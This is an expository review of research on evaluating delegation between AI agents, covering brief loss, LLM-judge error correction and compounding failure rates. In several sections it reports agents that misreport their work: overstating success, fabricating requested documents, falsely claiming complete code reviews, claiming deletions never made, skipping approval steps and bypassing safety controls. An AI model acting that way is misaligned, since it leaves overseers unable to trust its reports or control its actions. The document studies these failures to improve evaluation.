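After its own paper attracted attention, Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool. The benchmark did not measure whether models completed their tasks or whether users were satisfied. Its tool setup was also simpler than production systems, which may add verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight. The note puts the damage at roughly 19–34% for strong models over 20 edits, and at under 1% for Python. These qualifications are fair, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how much the additional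 safeguards help.

DELEGATE-52 also tests one model's repeated edits, with no orchestrator writing the briefs and no agent relying on another's report. Each instruction fully specifies its task, so any damage must come from the model that carried it out. The results are therefore good evidence about whether a model does what its brief asks, but they provide no evidence about failures that arise between agents.

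### Written rules and unclear authority

An agent can also depart from its brief by acting when it should have asked. DelegationBench tests this with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move an image to the trash or to delete it permanently. Ten models each judged all 156 scenarios five times.

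Pochampally gave three of the ten models a written policy that determined the right decision, and they followed it almost perfectly. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. The few errors were all unnecessary questions. This suggests that agents will usually respect limits that the delegator states explicitly in the brief, although the cases were short and mostly synthetic.

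The results were much less consistent where no rule settled the matter. The models agreed with the majority of three student annotators on between 51% and 73% of scenarios. Even a high score can be misleading, and matched pairs help reveal when it is. A simple keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios agreed with the annotators 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so its decisions mostly didn't depend on the features that ought to matter.

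Switching between equivalent versions of the same question also changed how often one model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points. All the models asked for permission less often when they carried out the tasks with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two setups differ in several ways. Still, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will ask for permission should watch it work and not rely on what it says it would do.

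The right answers are also uncertain. When the instruction no longer requested the proposed action, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. In 8 of those 12 scenarios, however, most annotators still thought the agent should act. An evaluator who reads limits on authority literally would agree with the models, so scoring agents on agreement with people can give the opposite result from scoring them on obedience to the instruction.

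### Violations that leave a good result

Some violations of a brief can't be detected from the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* examined what goes wrong when people delegate to agents, collecting 163,487 Reddit posts and identifying 6,623 descriptions of failures. It sorted these into a taxonomy called MANDATE, which has 23 categories in seven groups. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of the failures, and departures from an agreed or expected course of action made up 11.5%. In another 7.5% the agent did work outside the task, in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.3% it bypassed a safety or security control.

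These percentages reflect what people post about, mostly in coding forums, so they aren't failure rates. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures that most respondents had encountered were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist.

Suppose the brief tells the retrieval agent to show its query to the finance team for approval before running it. The agent skips this step but returns the correct figure, €10 million, so it passes every test of the figures. To catch the omission, the evaluator has to check the trace for an approval that came before the query. Researchers in process mining, who study business procedures through event logs, call this conformance checking. Someone has to specify the expected events in advance, because a program can't detect a missing request without a rule for when the agent should make one.

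A human reviewer may recognise a violation that nobody thought to write a check for, but people are likely to miss some of the most serious ones. In the survey, respondents tended to expect the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. They were rating written descriptions, so this is evidence about their expectations and not about how many failures they would catch.

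Reviewers also disagree with each other. The three DelegationBench annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. Evaluators should have at least two people grade the same work independently, without telling them which agent produced it, and publish how often they agree. Reviewers also shouldn't see an automatic verdict before grading. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether AI shopping and film recommendations exist in the catalogue. Its labelling form showed human labellers an LLM judge's verdict, which the paper notes pulls their labels towards the judge's.

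### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Human review is slow, so many evaluators use an LLM judge. They give it the brief, the work and, where the procedure matters, the trace, and ask whether the agent met each requirement. But a judge may accept work that only looks right. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how similar damaged documents were to the originals, and compared its ratings with those of their own programs. The rank correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 when the two documents were similar in length, which made the damage less obvious. The LLM judges tended to score damaged documents too high.

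An evaluator can correct for such errors after measuring how often they occur in a calibration set, a sample of work that both people and the judge have graded. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the faithful work in this set and rejects 70% of the unfaithful work. It then passes 50% of a large number of new handoffs. Some of those passes are mistakes, so the true share of faithful work must be lower than 50%.

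Let θ be the true share of faithful work, p the share that the judge passes, q₁ the probability that it passes faithful work (its sensitivity), and q₀ the probability that it rejects unfaithful work (its specificity). The passes consist of faithful work that the judge rightly accepts and unfaithful work that it wrongly accepts:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.50 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.20}{0.65} \approx 31\%$$

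As a check, if 31 of 100 handoffs are faithful, the judge passes about 29 of them and about 21 of the other 69, or about 50 in total. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, was published in 1978 to correct for errors in screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

With this judge, the uncorrected rate is too high when true fidelity is below 86% and too low when it is above that. A perfect agent would score only 95%, because the judge would wrongly fail one handoff in 20.

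The corrected figure is often quite uncertain. Suppose the calibration set contains 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful handoffs, and the judge grades 1,000 others. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval around 31% that runs from about 20% to 42%. Grading even many more handoffs with the judge would hardly narrow the interval, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels, especially those for the 100 unfaithful cases. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten cases of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

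With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of non-existent items for one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A weak judge also makes the estimate unreliable. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge monitoring agents that handled customer transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the operators learn almost nothing about the true failure rate.

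Comparing two receiving agents is riskier still, because the judge may make different errors on each agent's work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality by the denominator of the formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion that the weaker model was better. Evaluators should therefore label a sample of each agent's work before comparing corrected rates.

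The correction also repairs only the overall rate, not individual verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out in the total, but 24 items still had the wrong verdict. A corrected rate may be enough for a company that wants to know how often its retrieval agent follows a brief. It can't identify the one run in which the agent altered financial records, so for hard limits the evaluator should check the access log of every run.

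## What gets lost in the brief and in the report back?

Checking the work against the brief does not check the brief itself or the report back. The orchestrator can omit a requirement from the brief, compress it until it is ambiguous, or add one that nobody asked for. The receiving agent can leave its failures out of the report or claim work it did not do. Both messages are usually free text, so no software rejects a bad one. Zhu and colleagues point out that a correct specification then depends on what the orchestrator happens to write, with no typed contract to enforce it.

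### How a brief loses or gains requirements

The simplest fault is leaving needed information out of the brief. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where language models build AI agents, an orchestrator sends work to a coding agent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for its context. Each call starts a new conversation, so the coding agent has only the contents of those fields and what it finds in the workspace files. For each failure over a missing detail, *AppSci-Bench* checked whether the orchestrator had the detail but did not pass it on. This happened in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), mostly in compliance-review tasks. Compliance builds with such a loss scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for other compliance builds.

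The omission may not have caused that gap, since an orchestrator that leaves out one detail may make other mistakes too. On the other hand, 9.9% is a lower bound, because the researchers counted a failure as the coding agent's error if the orchestrator passed on the detail only after the coding agent had written the code.

Compression is harder to spot because some of the original words remain. An orchestrator might shorten "the three named products, net of returns" to "net sales of our main products". The retrieval agent then has to guess which products are the main ones and whether "net" refers to returns or to tax.

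Two measures cover these faults. Requirement recall is the share of the specification's requirements that the brief conveys, which is the first link of delegation fidelity. Unsupported additions are requirements in the brief that nothing in the specification supports. Suppose the sales brief conveys four of the five requirements but also limits the search to the online shop and excludes orders under €100. With TP for requirements correctly conveyed, FN for those omitted and FP for those added,

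$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Precision counts all additions equally, so an evaluator should also list them. A request for two decimal places would lower precision as much as the restriction to the online shop, even though the restriction could ruin the result.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two ratios to test how well models write briefs. Each of its 110 scenarios has between two and six roles and a shuffled list of information, including one useless item. The model must give every role what it needs and nothing else, first by listing the items and then by writing the prompts. A program checks the prompts for phrases that distinguish each item from the others. A response passes only if it has no omission and no leak in any role. On average, the 33 models passed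 17.2% of the time, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. The average response contained about 2.2 leaks.

One slip in any of the six prompts fails the whole response, so a low pass rate doesn't mean that most of each brief was wrong. The program also detects only items on the list, so it would miss a requirement that the orchestrator had invented. Invented requirements mattered a great deal in web search.

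### Delegated and direct web searches

*Lost in Delegation* compares a single agent that searches the web itself with an orchestrator that can search only through a receiving agent. Each question asks for several independent facts: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, GDP growth rates, or the launch years of products. Some of the facts predate the end of the models' training data, and others are more recent. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model, always using the same model as orchestrator and receiving agent. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator had to delegate every question, and under optional delegation it could answer from memory. The table gives average accuracy.

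| Set-up | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation lowered scores by about ten points when the model had no prior knowledge of the subject, but made little difference otherwise. In the worst case, GPT-5's score on recent GDP figures fell from 0.89 when working alone to 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, but better in 10, and Qwen gained up to 25 points on recent products.

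Many of the errors began in the briefs. An LLM judge compared each brief with the original question and copied out any words that narrowed or changed which item the question meant. Orchestrators often added such details, and for older books they were usually right. When GPT-5 had to delegate and named the type of work, such as a novel or a film, it was correct 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for recent ones. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, it instructed the receiving agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The agent correctly answered 2015 for the song, so the user got the wrong year for the novel.

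A receiving agent could notice such a mistake, but it may not. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked the receiving agent for a film. The agent came across the right book three times in its search results and still guessed 1913. Banning additions altogether would also exclude helpful ones. In one case the orchestrator added the correct author of an older book, which helped the receiving agent find the right work.

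Information also got lost in the report back. In one run, the orchestrator told the receiving agent to take GDP figures from the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors. The receiving agent did not report that it couldn't open the page, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. On items where a website blocked access, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. This gap of about 20 points is larger than the average gap in either period, but the comparison is not clean because the set-ups were not blocked on the same set of items.

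Orchestrators sent the same question out again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones. They rarely rejected a correct answer as wrong (0.3% or less). In one such case, the receiving agent correctly reported that a novel was published in 2016, but the orchestrator overruled it in favor of 2022.

Some of these faults occur without any delegation. Websites also refused 13% of single agents' attempts to open a page. Single agents put wrong guesses into their search queries too, although less often. About 7% of their consecutive searches repeated the previous one in different words, compared with 11% under delegation, and GPT-5 accounts for most of that increase. But a single agent sees its own guess next to the search results, and the error message when a page fails, so it has a better chance of changing course.

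Some of the lost accuracy may come from splitting up the search budget rather than from the messages. A single agent with five books to look up could divide its ten searches as it liked, while each receiving agent got two searches per brief. The orchestrator could delegate a hard question again, but the next agent started from scratch.

### How often does a brief go off target?

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* tries to put a number on briefing losses. Suppose that each brief goes off target with probability q, independently of the others. One brief stays on target with probability 1 − q, and all h briefs in a run do so with probability (1 − q)^h. The probability that at least one of them goes wrong is the remainder:

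$$P(\text{misalignment} \mid h \text{ handoffs}) = 1-(1-q)^h$$

If q is 0.10, a run with 4 handoffs has a 34% chance of misalignment and a run with 14 has a 77% chance.

To estimate q, the share of briefs that stay on target, the paper uses 1,012 traces from five multi-agent frameworks, with labels from MAST, a taxonomy of failures in such systems. The labels show whether agents became misaligned at any point in a run, but not which brief was at fault. The paper therefore counts the handoffs in each trace and finds the q that best fits all the traces together. The pooled estimate is 0.90.

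This figure is weak because the frameworks differ in more than their number of handoffs. MetaGPT's runs have a median of 4 handoffs and ChatDev's have 14, yet the share of misaligned runs is almost the same, 63.2% and 62.1%. Solving the formula for each framework at its median gives about 0.78 for MetaGPT and 0.93 for ChatDev, so 0.90 describes neither. MetaGPT's runs may go wrong for reasons unrelated to briefing, such as the tasks it received or the format of its logs. Its handoff count hardly varies, so its data are not enough to separate these reasons from q.

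The paper itself calls the pooled estimate unidentified and prefers a version in which each framework f has its own baseline rate of misalignment, α_f:

$$P(\text{misalignment} \mid f, h) = 1-(1-\alpha_f)(1-q)^h$$

q is now estimated only from differences between runs of the same framework. The estimate rises to 0.939 (95% confidence interval 0.935 to 0.960), which means about one brief in 16 goes off target. The fitted baseline is zero for ChatDev and 0.525 for MetaGPT, so most of MetaGPT's misalignment no longer counts as briefing loss. The correction is sensible, but the evidence that misalignment increases with the number of handoffs comes almost entirely from one framework, Magentic, with 195 traces.

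Failure may also cause extra handoffs, since a run that has already gone wrong tends to repeat steps. This would make briefs look worse than they are. Briefs are also unlikely to fail independently. An orchestrator that mistakes a novel for a film will probably repeat the mistake in its next brief, so ten bad briefs may stem from a single error.

The paper treats a misdirected handoff as a total loss, so at its estimate of 0.90, each extra layer of delegation would lose 10% of the useful work through briefing. If misdirected agents still returned half of what was needed, the loss would be only 5%. The 0.90 is best read as a rough fit to one collection of benchmark runs. Operators can estimate the briefing rate for their own system by comparing a sample of its briefs with the specifications.

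### True claims and disclosed failures

A report also needs two scores. The first is the share of its claims that are true, which is already used for the link from work to report. The second is the share of the agent's unresolved failures that the report discloses. If a query fails and the agent switches to a different source, the report should disclose the switch, but it doesn't need to mention a query that succeeded on retry.

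Suppose the retrieval agent's query for refunds fails, and one product's September sales don't load. The report claims that the figures cover three products, are in euros, are net of returns and came through read-only access. It mentions the September gap but not the failed refund query. Three of the four claims are true, for a score of 0.75, and the report discloses one of the two failures, for a score of 0.5. The second score is undefined for runs without unresolved failures, so the evaluator should total the disclosed failures and all unresolved failures over many runs, then divide the first total by the second.

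Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not call a claim unfaithful merely because a test was missing, and they left claims that the records couldn't settle as unresolved. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). This is the share of reports, not of claims, and a long report has more chances to include an unfaithful claim.

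The same researchers also sorted 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them, and found that about 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code threw away every instruction for creating them because each one began with a comment. A check that the agent had changed the file would still have passed. The 69% may not hold for all unfaithful claims, since users are more likely to notice a failed repair than a faulty explanation.

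Omitted failures need their own score because a report can mislead even when everything it says about the work it describes is true. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes a Spotify task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the requested additions but abandoned the removals. It marked the task as complete and listed the additions without mentioning the removals. The listed additions would all count as true claims, but the report's disclosure score would be zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro went further in a Gmail task, reporting that it had deleted every eligible thread when it had run out of its query quota and deleted nothing.

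Sometimes the agent also fabricates evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not obtain a document, such as a medical record or a policy report, and wrote one under the requested filename. A check that the file exists would pass, so the evaluator has to look for the download in the trace. The tests deliberately used broken tools and missing files, so they don't show how often agents fabricate documents in ordinary work.

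### More reading, fewer admissions

To measure how delegation affects reporting, an evaluator has to control which agents delegate, because agents that choose for themselves may delegate mainly on certain kinds of task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran a controlled experiment with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models. Each model reviewed five collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and had to state what its review covered. The instructions required subagents for substantial parts of the work in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half. There were 20 runs for each combination of model, collection and condition, 1,200 in total, and every agent obeyed the instruction.

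A program used the trace to determine which files had been read, counting a file as touched if the main agent or any subagent had seen at least one line unique to it. For reviews that missed a file, an LLM judge decided whether the final response admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of response misleading.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
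|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Explicit false claims among all runs | 34.5% | 16.3% |

All six models read more and found more of the planted defects when they had to delegate. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the user was less likely to be told. Without subagents, 66 of the incomplete reviews (19%) openly admitted a gap, compared with 12 (6%) with subagents.

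The change came mostly from the Claude models, whose misleading share among incomplete reviews rose from 65% to 88%. The GPT models' share was already near 100% without subagents, so it could hardly rise. This doesn't establish that delegation makes an agent less honest, because the 195 reviews that stayed incomplete are a different group from the 342, and some may have missed only a few files that the main agent didn't know about.

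The experiment also judged only the final response to the user, so it could not show whether a subagent falsely reported that it had read its share or the main agent turned an honest partial report into a claim of completeness. Both are possible, and Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. To locate the fault, an evaluator would have to score each subagent's report separately with the two measures above.

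False claims of coverage matter because users rely on them. In a larger evaluation of 12 models that chose whether to delegate, reviews falsely reported as complete missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for reviews that touched every file.

### When is a short context worth the loss?

The main argument for accepting these losses is that delegation keeps the orchestrator's context short. The context is the text that the model reads before each step, and models tend to do worse as it grows. In production records of coding agents, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reports an average of 4,194 characters for a tool result and 7,694 for a brief and its report combined. A subtask with ten tool calls would therefore add about 42,000 characters to the orchestrator's context if the orchestrator did the work itself, but fewer than 8,000 if it delegated. For a subtask with a single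 call, delegation would make the context longer.

A short context also protects the orchestrator from other agents' errors, because a wrong finding that enters its context stays there for the rest of the task. Suppose a task produces 100 findings, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. An orchestrator that reads all of them has a 13% chance of reading no errors (0.98^100). If it reads ten summaries instead, each with the same 2% risk, the chance is 82%. The paper estimates, however, that the extra layer keeps only about 54% of the findings a single agent would keep.

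The trade is real, but both figures are exaggerated. The paper acknowledges that one wrong fact seldom ruins a task. Its 54% figure combines the briefing loss with the rate at which agents mentioned a search result in their next step. A result counts as lost even if the agent had no use for it. A subagent's report is also a different kind of text from a single search step.

This picture fits the two experiments better than either formula does. Delegation helped with reviews of hundreds of files. A brief like "read these 40 files" is easy to write, and single agents left much unread even though every collection fitted into their context. Delegation hurt in searches for four or five facts, which fit easily into one agent's context. For those searches, the brief had to identify something the orchestrator knew nothing about.

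Returning every receiving agent's full trace would prevent much of the loss on the way back, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context, which delegation was meant to keep short. One compromise is to ask for a brief list of failures with each report. *Lost in Delegation* tried this on recent GDP figures by telling receiving agents to name the pages they couldn't open. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.51 under optional delegation and from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b fell by 8 and 9 points. Disclosing a failure can help an orchestrator recover from it, but only if the orchestrator uses the information well.

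## How much system failure can the components' own error rates explain?

Even if every brief and report were perfect, a chain of imperfect agents would fail fairly often. Before attributing failures to the way agents work together, an evaluator needs to know how many the agents' own errors would produce. The usual estimate, called the independence baseline, multiplies the components' separate success rates. Real systems often break its assumptions, so a gap between the baseline and the observed rate doesn't measure interaction. Adding up the components' failure rates gives a more cautious test that needs fewer assumptions.

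### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose the company tests its three agents separately on correct inputs. The retrieval agent succeeds 95% of the time, the analysis agent with its currency tool 90%, and the writing agent 92%. In 1,000 runs, the retrieval agent gets 950 right. The analysis agent gets 90% of those right, which leaves 855, and the writing agent gets 92% of those right, which leaves about 787:

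$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 \approx 0.787$$

The expected failure rate is therefore 21.3%, about twice that of the weakest agent.

If all k steps have the same error rate ε, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies a formula of the same form to briefs that lose the user's intent as they pass along a chain of agents. If each handoff loses 3%, the total loss is 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is illustrative, not measured.

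Even small error rates compound in long chains. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a fully correct run falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) and to 36.6% at 100 steps (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Patel and colleagues, who work for the company Lyzr, use the 36.6% figure to argue for having several models vote on every step.

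Real systems don't always follow this curve. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* found three frameworks with high baseline failure rates that the number of handoffs did not explain: MetaGPT, AppWorld (59%) and HyperAgent (74%).

The component rates must come from tests on correct inputs, which are sometimes hard to construct. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) avoids this by using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs one at a time. The researchers can calculate the correct position before every move, so they can test a model on a random sample of moves without playing the whole game. For the sales summary, somebody would have to prepare correct sales figures for the analysis agent and a correct analysis for the writing agent.

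### What the product assumes

The baseline is an accurate prediction only under four assumptions:

- **Independence.** On any given task, an error by one component does not change another's chance of an error. Two agents that rely on the same faulty source break this assumption.
- **Equal difficulty.** Each component has the same chance of success on every task.
- **No recovery.** No component repairs an earlier error.
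- **Every step is necessary.** One wrong step is enough to spoil the final result.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the first and last of these before deriving the formula. Agents often break the third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, whose edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The agent often recovered, but an error made further failures more likely, though harder tasks may account for some of the drop.

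Checks between steps can make an even larger difference. In another illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues, each handoff has an 8% chance of giving an agent more authority than its delegator had. After eight handoffs, 48.7% of tasks end in an action outside the original authority. If software blocks 95% of these expansions at each handoff, the figure falls to 3.2%.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared the product of the subtasks' separate success rates with actual results from 19 models. The tasks involve requests to simulated online services, such as renewing an expired login or collecting every page of a list. Each subtask is tested both separately and as part of a chain of up to 20. For chains of two, the predicted and observed success rates were almost identical at about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%.

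Two of the assumptions probably failed. The grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on, so many steps were not strictly necessary. The models also tended to handle either most of a chain or little of it, so their errors did not multiply. One agent did all the work in these tests, but a chain of several agents relies on the same assumptions.

The 33-point surplus can hide problems caused by combining the subtasks. Wan and colleagues found that failures concentrated on the final answer and on subtasks that interacted badly with earlier work. In 169 of 219 failed runs, the agent put the simulated services into the correct state but submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these runs were in two of the nine simulated environments.

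### Hard tasks are hard for everyone

Shared difficulty alone can put a system above the baseline. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and each of two components always succeeds on the easy tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the hard ones. Within each type of task, their errors are independent.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component succeeds | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
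| Second component succeeds | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Both succeed | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the components' average success rates gives a baseline of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, but both components succeed together on 82% of tasks. If the system's observed success rate is 0.81, one run in 100 failed for a reason that the components' own errors do not explain. An evaluator could easily conclude that nothing went wrong between the components, because the observed rate matches the baseline.

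The effect grows with the number of components. Ten such components have a baseline of 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, but all ten succeed on about 55% of tasks because they always succeed on the easy half. A system that succeeds on 45% of tasks would beat its baseline by about ten points, even though interaction failures reduced its success rate by about ten points.

The remedy is to measure the components' success rates separately for each level of difficulty, multiply them within each level, and then average the results, weighted by how often each level occurs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to three models that read the official hazard warnings for chemicals from images of web pages, separating substances with one warning from those with several. None of the models failed on substances with one warning. On substances with several, GPT-5-mini failed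 in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70.

Such groups help only if they capture what makes a task hard. All seven of Gemini's failures came from the same substance, so even the group with several warnings mixed easy and hard cases. In *APIFlow-Bench*, raising the overall success rate on separate subtasks, 92.9%, to the 20th power would have predicted a success rate of only about 23%. Wan and colleagues calculated the rates for each model and environment separately, which is one reason their prediction was higher, at 41.4%, though still far below what the models achieved.

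### Do correlated errors make long chains worse?

Some papers claim that positively correlated errors push success below the product. For two components with success rates p₁ and p₂, the opposite is true:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \text{Cov}$$

Cov is the covariance of the two outcomes, which is positive when the components tend to succeed or fail together. In the table above, it is 0.01, the difference between 0.82 and 0.81.

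*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlation makes the number of failed steps vary more between runs, and concludes that fewer runs will have no failures. Correlation does increase the variation, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If the average number of failures stays the same and failures are concentrated in some runs, other runs have fewer, and more runs may have none.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each succeed half the time, so the product of their success rates is one quarter. The run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed whenever a coin lands heads, but it never succeeds if one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, because the steps are then negatively correlated.

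*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) allows that clustering can raise or lower success. To explain the lower rate, it gives the example of an early misreading that makes everything depending on it fail as well. Such cascades happen, but they don't reduce the number of fully correct runs, because the misreading had already spoiled the run. The exact formula for three steps is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = P(1) \times P(2 \mid 1) \times P(3 \mid 1, 2)$$

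where P(2 | 1) is the chance that step 2 is correct when step 1 was correct. How badly step 2 does after an error does not enter the formula. A cascade may make a failed run more harmful or harder to repair, but the run counts as one failure either way.

With three or more steps, pairwise correlations alone don't determine the joint success rate. But if the same tasks are hard for every component, and errors are otherwise independent, the joint success rate is at least the product of the components' individual success rates.

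A success rate below the product therefore needs another explanation. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, correctly explains that accuracy rises above the product when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and falls below it when errors are spread over different cases or arise at handoffs.

Only errors in the handoff between components would be interaction failures. Suppose one component fails on 20% of invoices but never on refunds, the other fails on 20% of refunds but never on invoices, and half the tasks are of each kind. Each component succeeds on 90% of tasks, but both succeed on only 80%, which is the lowest rate their own failures can produce. This is below the 81% baseline for independent failures, even though there were no handoff errors.

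### Adding the failure rates

The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of components. Give the company's three agents correct inputs for the same 1,000 tasks, and they fail on 50, 100 and 80 of them. If no two agents fail on the same task, there are 230 tasks with a failure. If they do overlap, there are fewer. The limit needs two premises:

1. Each component's failure rate on correct inputs carries over to the system.
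2. The system succeeds whenever all its components do.

It then follows that

$$P(\text{system failure}) \leq 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23$$

The limit holds even when the agents' errors aren't independent, including when one agent's error causes another's. If the retrieval agent returns a wrong total and this leads the analysis agent to make an error, the run is already counted among the 50 in which the retrieval agent erred.

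Suppose the system fails in 35% of runs. The components' own error rates then can't explain the failures in at least 12% of runs (0.35 − 0.23 = 0.12), before allowing for sampling error. The table compares this case with two other ways the agents' failures could overlap.

| Overlap of the agents' failures | Failure they explain | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 0.213 | 0.137 |
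| None | 0.23 | 0.12 |

An evaluator who knows only the average rates can't tell which row applies, and should claim no more than the 0.12.

The sum is most useful for short chains of reliable components. GPT-5.5 failed about 5.1% of the separate subtasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, so for a chain of 20 the failure rates add up to 102%. No system can fail more than 100% of the time, so the test could never find excess failure in a chain that long. Grouping the steps into a few larger components and testing each group as a unit can get around this, but problems between the steps inside a group then count as component failures.

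The sum has to cover every component, including the orchestrator. If the orchestrator has the full specification but leaves "net of returns" out of a brief, it has produced a wrong result from correct inputs, which is a component failure. Evaluators who test only the three other agents would mistake it for an interaction failure.

The same applies to any rule that combines answers. Tunctürk and colleagues include the voting software's failure rate in their model of a three-way vote. If the software failed on 5% of tasks, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the second-best of the three models.

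### Interaction failures or different inputs?

If the failure rate is above the limit, at least one of the two premises is false. If the first is false, the components fail more often in use than they did in their tests, usually because the inputs are different. If the second is false, the system sometimes fails even though every component has done its own job correctly. This is called an interaction failure, and the double currency conversion is an example.

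Different inputs can produce a gap of this size. In the hazard-warning experiment, Qwen would fail about 21% of the time if half the substances had several warnings, and about 34% of the time if 80% did, the share Tunctürk and colleagues assume for their system. That 13-point rise is larger than the company's unexplained gap of 0.12, and it can happen without any agent misunderstanding another.

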